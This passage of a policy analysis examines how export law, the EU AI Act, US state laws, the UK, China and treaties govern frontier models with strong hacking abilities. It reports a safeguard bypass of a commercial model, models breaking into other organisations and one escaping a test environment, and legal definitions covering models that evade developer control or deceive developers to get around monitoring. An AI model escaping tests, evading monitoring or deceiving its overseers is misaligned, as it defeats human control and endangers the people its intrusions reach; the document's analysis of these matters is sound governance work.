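Harvard Law Review doubts that using a model remotely releases any technology. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet, and that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to change this. The vote suggests that many members thought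 existing law did not cover remote use, though legislators sometimes vote to spell out a power that an agency already has.

The strongest argument for Commerce is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, giving people access to it could amount to slowly releasing the technology.

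Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to something like the source code that programmers write, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of such laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why laborious questioning of a model should count as one. The comparison helps foreigners inside the United States more than users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. A user in Paris has to rely on the simpler argument that Anthropic never sent any code. Because distillation takes so many questions, the danger is a much better reason to limit heavy or suspicious use than to ban even a single question.

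Another theory is that the model's answers are themselves the export. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item. If Fable 5 explained how to build an attack tool that the regulations control, the explanation could count as technology, and the user would clearly have received it. According to a Just Security essay on model outputs, frontier models can probably already generate controlled technical information, though the rules assume separate transfers between known parties.

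This theory avoids the argument about release, but it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. Fable 5's answers about holiday plans or a shop's website contain nothing the regulations control. Lutnick's letter named the models, not any kind of answer, and did not identify a controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Commerce could reply that nobody can tell in advance which answers will be dangerous, so it has to control all of them. In that case, as Rozenshtein argues, the legality of a blanket ban would depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which was the fact in dispute.

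Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that a company has already made widely available to the public. But to claim that it had published Fable 5, Anthropic would have had to argue that letting people use the model counts as distributing it. That would have been awkward, because Commerce needed much the same point to call access an export.

Sanctions law might not have served the government better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers a wider range of dealings than export law, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But the act forbids the president to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers might count as such.

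### Why weights are a clearer case

Transferring the weights largely removes the legal difficulty, because whoever has them can run the model without the developer. Rozenshtein calls weights "the actual technology item itself". Copying Mythos 5's weights to a server in Frankfurt would send an identifiable item out of the country, and giving a foreign employee in California access to them would probably be a release. Published weights generally fall outside the regulations.

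A control on weights would have done little about the safeguard bypass that worried the government, because Fable 5's customers never received the weights. It would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. Commerce therefore had a strong legal basis for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling customers' access to the model, which mattered far more to the bypass.

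The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, put the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP on the control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein treat it as rescinded, but Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* described a policy of non-enforcement in June 2026, and the export-control specialist Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on models. The restriction on weights may therefore still be law. Unlike the June order, it set a threshold that every developer could know in advance.

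### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

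The Export Control Reform Act shields most export decisions from the ordinary court review that other agencies face, so challengers mainly have to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion claimed the order exceeded both the export act and the emergency-powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

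The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion had dropped its claims by 7 July (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, 2026, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Anthropic never sued over the order. It was negotiating with the department, preparing to sell shares to the public and already in court with the government over the Pentagon's supply-chain label. A company in that position has good reasons to settle, so another short order could also end before a judge rules on it.

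### The order as a substitute for a threshold

The six questions show how little of a threshold rule the order contained.

| Question | Answer under the June order |
|---|---|
| Who defines the line? | Nobody. Lutnick named two models and no level of ability |
| Who measures? | Unclear. Amazon's report prompted the order, and Kessler said that CAISI assesses models |
| Whom must the developer tell? | Nobody in advance. Anthropic had to apply to BIS once it had the letter |
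| Who decides? | The Commerce Department, without formal sign-off from other departments |
| What must follow? | No foreign access without a licence, with prison possible for wilful violations |
| Whom does it reach? | Anthropic, for two models and their foreign users |

The fifth row shows the best argument for the order. Anthropic obeyed within hours, whereas a developer can ignore everything the government finds in the voluntary review. The two procedures may also reinforce each other. Kessler told lawmakers that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the June executive order, so a developer that would otherwise skip the review has a reason to take part.

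If criminals had been using a bypass to attack hospitals, waiting for a formal hearing would have been indefensible, but an emergency power can include a hearing afterwards. The FAA can revoke a certificate immediately, and the holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which has 60 days to decide. Lutnick's letter told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but the company had no comparable independent body to appeal to.

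The government had not stated a threshold, so Anthropic could not have known that it was about to cross one. It had tested Fable 5 with the government, and the Commerce Department's CAISI later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove a political motive, but a published standard would have let the government show that it would treat OpenAI the same way.

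The order also matched the danger poorly because it legally restricted only foreigners. It stopped everyone only since Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities. If the company had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using the same bypass. Developers that learn to check nationalities will be able to comply with a future order without stopping domestic misuse. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a business whose internal software passes requests to a controlled model may have to keep its foreign employees from using that software.

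Attackers could also use other models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai released capable models that anyone could download at about the same time. It concedes that this does not prove those models match Mythos, and that an export control can buy time, which it considers "worth something". But that time is worth less because the order also cut off defenders. The foreign users who lost access included UK AISI, which was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Andrew Bloster of the security firm Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world had become wary of depending on models that could disappear from the market.

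The order may also affect whether and how researchers report weaknesses in safeguards. Amazon's researchers found a bypass, and within days one of the company's main AI partners had lost its best product. Others in their position might hesitate to report what they find, or report it only to the developer.

Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic devised the criteria while defending its own product, so an outsider should check how it weights them. The scale also covers only safeguard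 failures, so a model such as Mythos 5, which has few cyber safeguards to bypass, could be far more dangerous and still get no score.

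## Binding law in the European Union, US states and elsewhere

The June export order took two models off the market without stating a threshold, but the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have published rules that define in advance which models they cover. None of these laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. They differ most in what officials can do after a release. The European Commission can demand that a developer change or withdraw a model and can fine a developer that refuses, while the states can mainly punish a failure to disclose.

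### How a model comes to carry "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Article 2(1)). A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. All developers of these models, whom the act calls "providers", must document them and publish a summary of their training data. The duties that concern hacking apply only to models with "systemic risk".

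Under Article 51, a model enters that category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, benchmark results and the number of users.

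A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model has crossed or will cross the compute threshold. It may then try to show that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to a law firm blog's summary of the Commission's guidelines (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

None of these steps requires anyone to measure hacking ability. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that was unusually good at breaking into networks would fall below the threshold for the presumption, so the Commission would have to notice and designate it. A narrow model trained only to write exploits might not count as general-purpose, in which case the Commission could not designate it. The capability test compares models with the most advanced ones, so a model that can take over a company's network today may no longer meet it in three years, even if the networks are no safer. The compute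 threshold stays the same unless the Commission changes it, which Article 51 allows.

### Who decides how much cyber risk is acceptable

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties. They must test the model, including by attacking it. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing the model as well as selling it. They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and they must protect the model against theft and intrusion.

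The EU's AI Act addresses cyberattacks through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Providers can follow the code to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Meta declined in 2025. Companies that don't sign have to show the Commission by other means that they comply.

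The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The code applies to attacks that a model runs alone and to uplift, meaning help that makes attacks easier for unskilled people or makes skilled attackers more destructive.

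A signatory first writes a safety framework that divides each risk into tiers, usually defined by what the model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The signatory then tests the model, normally with help from qualified outside evaluators, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory must add safeguards or hold the model back. The signatory must also send the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market.

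The provider therefore decides first how much cyber risk is acceptable. Commitment 1 of the code requires a framework that keeps systemic risks "acceptable", but the code does not specify a score on a cyber range or a maximum probability of a power cut. The Commission can challenge a lax tier by arguing that the provider has not met its duty to mitigate under Article 55. If the provider disagreed, the Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final decision.

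When the code's safety chapter appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that it went far beyond industry practice. For example, a signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year after the duties began to apply. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, with outside experts if it wishes. A European Commission FAQ describes informal technical dialogues with providers as the usual way to check compliance, with formal powers in reserve.

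Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a provider comply with its duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that ignores a request. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The clause on withdrawal, a harsher measure, mentions no evaluation. A court would probably still expect solid evidence, because both measures must be "necessary and appropriate".

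These powers work better on a model that the developer runs on its own servers than on an open-weight one, because the company can withdraw a hosted model immediately by switching off access. They are also of limited use in the days before a launch, because the act sets no waiting period and the AI Office may receive the report on a model as late as launch day.

### Enforcement so far

The regime was first tested before the Commission had these powers. In spring 2026 the Commission discussed Claude Mythos Preview with Anthropic, which also offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, according to Agence Europe. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU Commission Opens Formal AI Act Inquiry Into Anthropic's Unreleased Mythos Model* called these talks a formal inquiry, but the Commission could not yet compel the company to answer.

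After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during tests in the summer, both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests about the security of test environments, the use of outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

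On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which would limit any system that relies on self-reporting.

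OpenAI and Anthropic had replied to the Commission's requests for information by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, which expected a formal investigation to open in December or January. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reported a Commission spokesman as saying that it had only sent the requests and was assessing the answers. Several headlines had announced an investigation as early as October. The Commission has not fined either company or asked either to withdraw a model.

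Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do next. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 recruits join the original 40, the total will be about half that number. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations.

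### Where the AI Act stops

The act is weakest before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Lawyers have argued that the Commission therefore can't act on the summer's incidents, because they happened during testing.

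Punto Informatico reported a middle position from a Commission official, who said the Commission will not apply the act during testing but considers that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This makes sense as policy, but the act's text gives it limited support. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, which an agent does not do by breaking into a server. The research exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines such testing as a deliberate exercise to gather data, which hardly describes an escape.

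Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. A company testing a model that it already sells in the EU cannot easily invoke the exemption for work done before a model reaches the market. If the model is new, the Commission could wait until it is sold and then ask whether the company had assessed the risks of developing it. The Commission would still have no power over a model that the company never sells.

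Whether the act covers purely internal use is also disputed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it internally for processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its European products could therefore be covered. A recital, part of the act's explanatory preamble, goes further, suggesting that the obligations for models with systemic risk should always apply, and European Commission (2024) guidance interprets the exception for internal use in the same way. But the same recital exempts models used solely for research before they reach the market, and a company that wanted to avoid the act could label almost any early use of a model as research.

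Article 2(3) separately exempts AI systems that people supply or use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Mythos Preview would not qualify, because its users included banks and software companies as well as the US National Security Agency. Other cases are less clear because, as Verfassungsblog points out, national security and public security are hard to separate. A police unit's investigation of ransomware in hospitals, for example, might count as either. Article 2(3) also mentions only AI systems, not the models inside them, so a developer that supplied a model only to a defence ministry might still have to meet the duties in Article 55.

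### Three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a common template. Their compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and none lets officials designate a dangerous model that falls below it. EU law would presumptively cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but California's would exempt it.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
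|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, on the same template | Large frontier developers, on the same template |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Essentially the same | Essentially the same |
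| Report on a new model | By the day of release | By the day of release | By the day of release |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
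| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Can an official stop a release? | No | No | No |

The list of harms matters more than the numbers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, three kinds of model conduct can make a risk "catastrophic": giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evading the control of the developer or user.

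The definition of catastrophic risk does not include expert-level help with a cyberattack. If a criminal used a model to find his way into a water company's control system, directed each step himself and poisoned 60 people, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition because he supervised the model. It would probably fall inside if he typed in the goal and left the model to run overnight. Most developers' cyber thresholds concern help to human attackers, but SB 53 does not require a company to treat that help as a catastrophic risk. According to Latham & Watkins, all three laws also exclude information that is already public in similar form and lawful activity by the federal government.

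The definition of an incident is also narrow. In California, a loss of control counts as an incident if it causes death or injury. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might not have to be reported.

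Each developer chooses its own capability thresholds. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it defines and assesses "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", as quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A company could set its cyber threshold very high and still comply with its own rule.

Auditors in Illinois will determine whether developers follow their published protocols, according to the law firm Akerman, but the state will not check the thresholds. An auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. Illinois will also accept compliance with federal rules that it designates as equivalent or stricter, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Federal preemption bills could displace all three laws.

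A court might be able to delay a release indirectly. California's general law on unfair competition lets the attorney general ask a judge to stop an unlawful business practice. The attorney general could argue that releasing a model without the required report is one. Even if the judge agreed, the developer could publish the report and then release the model, however dangerous it was.

### A withheld model and a released one

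A hypothetical Californian company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and has $2 billion in annual revenue. The model takes over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, as the newer Mythos Preview did. The company can keep the model in-house, give it to chosen partners or release it to everyone.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| In-house only | Research use is exempt; other internal use may be covered | A regular summary of the risks of internal use, sent to the state |
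| Chosen partners | Full duties, once a partner in the EU gets the model commercially | A public report by the time the first partner gets it |
| General release | Full duties, if the release includes the EU | The same public report |

If the company keeps the model in-house, California will know more about it than the EU will. Every three months, the company must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office cannot order any change, and the summary may leave out the risk that the model helps human hackers. If the company plans to sell the model in the EU, it should notify the Commission about the model's compute. If it never plans to sell the model there, it can argue that it has no obligations in the EU.

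Giving the model to partners changes the answer under both laws. Under the AI Act, a company can place a model on the market without charging for it, so a free trial for one German bank would probably count. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes it available for a third party to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, which looks like ordinary use. Anthropic's system card could serve as the public report SB 53 requires, because the law allows the required information to appear in a larger document.

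A general release adds little to the company's legal duties. Under the AI Act it should lead to a stricter risk assessment, because access for millions of unvetted users is riskier than access for 50 vetted organisations. The Commission could also evaluate the model and ask the company to restrict it. In California the company can launch once it publishes its report. Just Security proposed a power to pause the release of models above a defined harm threshold, but neither jurisdiction requires such a decision before release.

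### Whether disclosure laws are toothless

A law that cannot stop a dangerous release may seem to do little more than create paperwork. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with the full set of duties. A developer that expects to earn billions from a model might treat this as a minor cost.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that the paperwork creates a record that others can use later. The Midas Project, for example, could complain about GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published its safety rule. SB 53 also strengthens employees' position by protecting whistleblowers, according to a California Legislature analysis.

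The record could also matter in ordinary negligence cases. A hospital that lost its patient records in an attack and sued the developer would have to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A report stating that the model can take over small company networks would help with the first point, and a safeguard that the developer promised in its framework but never installed would help with the second. The hospital could not sue for the breach of SB 53, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Illinois also gives private parties no right to sue under its act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

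Even with a published record, the hospital would have trouble proving causation. It might never identify the attacker, let alone prove which model he used. The developer would argue that a criminal's choice broke the chain of responsibility, or that he could have done the same with a free model.

Akerman compares Illinois's law to US securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose risks and leaves investors to judge them. The comparison is useful partly because of where it fails. Investors can refuse to buy shares in a company whose disclosures they dislike, but a hospital can be attacked with a developer's model whatever it thinks of the developer's report.

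Requiring disclosure may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a company that promises less has fewer promises to break. The Commission can reject a vague framework as inadequate under Article 55, whereas a state attorney general has to rely on what the company wrote. The state laws can deter developers, but only if developers fear a lawsuit that may come years after the harm. They offer little protection against a company that discloses a danger accurately and releases the model anyway.

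### The United Kingdom

The UK has no statute on frontier AI, although UK AISI is one of the best government testers of cyber-capable models. The government said in July 2024 that it would place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not passed a law to do so. UK AISI tests models with companies' permission. It cannot demand access to a model, delay a launch or require a fix, so its finding that a model can take over a company network has no automatic legal effect.

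The closest existing rule concerns hacking tools. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, supplying an "article" in the belief that it is likely to be used in a computer crime is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. An article can be a program or data. Prosecutors might apply this to somebody who sells a model stripped of its safeguards on a criminal forum. They would struggle to convict a developer that vets its users and filters requests, because they would have to prove it believed that criminal use was likely. They might also have to show that giving access to a model on the developer's servers counts as supplying an article.

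### China

China requires a form of official clearance before some releases, but the review mainly tests political and social content. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, providers of public services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The accompanying technical standard has them check whether a model refuses prohibited requests. Most of the risks it lists concern illegal content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights, so a model could pass the review and still be very good at hacking. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview offered only to selected companies might escape the review.

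Other Chinese laws cover hacking more directly. The Criminal Law punishes people who provide programs designed specifically for breaking into computer systems, or any tool they know the recipient will use for such a crime. A general-purpose model is hard to describe as designed for break-ins, so a developer would normally be at risk only if it knew about a particular customer's plans. None of the main instruments in force at the start of 2026 set a cyber-capability threshold for AI models or required a developer to measure one.

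China's rules on software flaws would affect a capable model more in practice. Since September 2021, companies that make network products in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. People who discover flaws may not publish tools made specifically to exploit them, or share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory that ran its own Project Glasswing could tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but could not warn a French bank that relied on Windows until Microsoft had disclosed it. If an American laboratory's model found a flaw in a Chinese router and the laboratory told the manufacturer, the manufacturer would have to report it to the ministry within 48 hours.

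## Why no international agreement covers the threshold

No treaty requires a state to test AI models for hacking ability, or to do anything when a model is dangerously good at it. National rules can't fill this gap on their own, because an attacker in one country can use a model hosted in a second to break into a hospital in a third. Several existing agreements address related problems, and a government that wanted to act might try to stretch one of them to cover this one.

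### Treaties that make hacking a crime

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, commits its members to "a common criminal policy". They must make acts such as breaking into computers crimes under national law and help one another investigate. According to the Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols*, any state with a law or draft law that implements the treaty can apply to join. The United States and Japan are members, but Russia and China are not.

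Article 6 comes closest to covering AI models. Members must punish people who supply a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking and intend somebody to use it that way. Authorised security testing is exempt. Anthropic and OpenAI did not design their models primarily for hacking, and both try to stop criminals from using them, so neither company would commit this offence by selling access. Somebody who stripped the safeguards from a downloaded model, retrained it on exploits and sold it to a ransomware gang would probably commit it. Members can go further than the treaty. Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, a supplier need only believe that criminal use is likely.

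Guilt under Article 6 depends on the supplier's purpose, not on how well the program works. A company that sells a model as a general assistant is therefore not guilty, even if the model is extremely good at hacking.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, takes the same approach and includes an article on "misuse of devices", according to the list of articles on Mehmet Bedii Kaya's website. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th country ratifies it. Azerbaijan ratified it in April 2026, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Countries can sign until 31 December 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. The United States did not sign at the October 2025 ceremony, and a State Department spokesperson told The Record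 that it "continues to review the treaty". Qatar and Vietnam rejected the clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice, according to Verdragenbank.

Both treaties would be useful after an attack. Spanish police investigating a cyberattack on a hospital could ask American authorities to preserve a developer's records of what the attacker typed and hand them over. But this cooperation begins with a crime, and a model that has just crossed a threshold may not have harmed anyone yet.

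### Export lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, deals with trade in hacking tools. *Sovereign by necessity*, a draft paper from the University of Surrey (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), describes it as the successor to COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar members agree on lists of goods, but each government writes them into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

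In 2013 the members listed software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software". They defined intrusion software, roughly, as code that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections and then either takes or changes data, or makes a program follow an outsider's instructions. The list therefore controls the tools that produce exploits but not the exploits themselves.

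A model that writes exploits is a tool for generating intrusion software in the ordinary sense, but Fable 5 falls outside the list because nobody specially designed it for that. A small model retrained solely to write exploits might need an export licence, even if it was far worse at writing them than Mythos 5.

The 2013 text alarmed security researchers, who feared they would need a licence to tell a foreign software maker about a flaw. In 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. A future control on AI models would need a similar exemption to avoid obstructing programmes like Project Glasswing. The members also generally exempt software that anyone can obtain freely, an exemption that would probably cover published weights.

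Every member would have to agree to add an entry for models above some level of hacking ability. Russia is a member and could block it. China is not a member, so the entry would place no duty on Chinese developers. Some members, including Britain, Canada, France and Spain, worked around this kind of deadlock in 2023 and 2024 by putting similar controls on quantum computers into their national laws.

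Export rules also have little to do with a model that a developer uses in-house or offers only in its home country. Lawyers disagree about whether a foreigner's remote use of a model counts as an export, as the dispute over the June export order showed.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe opened a separate treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it. Hacking is arguably within its scope, since a cyberattack that shuts down an intensive-care ward affects the patients' right to life. Members must have procedures for assessing and reducing risks, and must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

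Article 3 excludes most of the cases that matter here. The treaty does not cover national defence, and members don't have to apply it to activities related to protecting their national security interests, though they must still respect international law. The treaty also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. Each member chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

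A model with exceptional hacking ability is an obvious candidate for the treaty's national-security exclusion. In the United States, the official who sets the threshold runs an intelligence agency, and the government wants to use the models that cross it. The United States could ratify the treaty and still treat its covered frontier models as a security matter. The exception for dangerous testing is a more promising way to bring these models under the treaty. If a model escaped from a test and disabled a hospital, other members could argue that the test had threatened human rights and that the developer's government should have supervised the test.

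### The duty not to let one's territory be used for harm

In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. The court said every state has a general obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

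If a criminal in Brazil used a model on servers in Virginia to shut down a Portuguese water company, Portugal could argue that the United States had to stop the attack once it knew about it. That knowledge would be hard to prove. If the NSA had tested the model and found that it could take over company networks, the United States would know about the general danger but not about this attacker. The duty is also only to make reasonable efforts, so the United States would not be responsible merely because the attack succeeded. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, rejects a general duty to prevent attacks that nobody has yet planned.

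Governments also disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. A UN group of government experts included a version of it among its voluntary norms in 2015. France and Germany treat it as law, but the United Kingdom has argued that state practice doesn't yet support a specific rule for cyberspace. If courts accepted general knowledge of a model's abilities as enough, a government that tested models would be more exposed to legal claims than one that didn't, which could discourage testing.

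### Bodies that can test, report and warn

Governments have set up several less formal bodies that move faster than treaties. One is the network of national AI institutes, which began in November 2024 when the United States hosted representatives from nine countries and the EU in San Francisco. China was not a member. In 2025 the institutes tested AI agents together, with UK AISI leading the cybersecurity tests. The institutes wanted to learn how to run comparable tests, so they did not issue official verdicts on particular models.

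Two members went further in July 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, UK AISI and the US testing centre CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a week after its release. Two governments can therefore produce a common measurement quickly, even of another country's model, but neither had any power to act on the result.

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and the code lists offensive cyber capabilities as a risk to examine. Since 2025, companies have been able to use a questionnaire that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes to describe how they follow the code. Participation is voluntary, and companies write their own answers and can complete the form without stating a threshold.

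The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to UN Today. The panel's job is to summarise research without prescribing policy, and both bodies deal only with civilian AI. The panel could still help countries without their own testers by explaining what a score on a cyber range means. But it would have to rely on published research, and much of the best evidence is in classified or company files.

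On 22 June 2026 the heads of cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They advised company boards to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment, tighten access and rehearse their response to a breach. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) called the warning unprecedented.

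The Five Eyes agencies' statement does not forecast when advanced AI hacking models will become publicly available, and it places no duties on the companies that make them. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* described it as a forecast that the public would have such models within the year.

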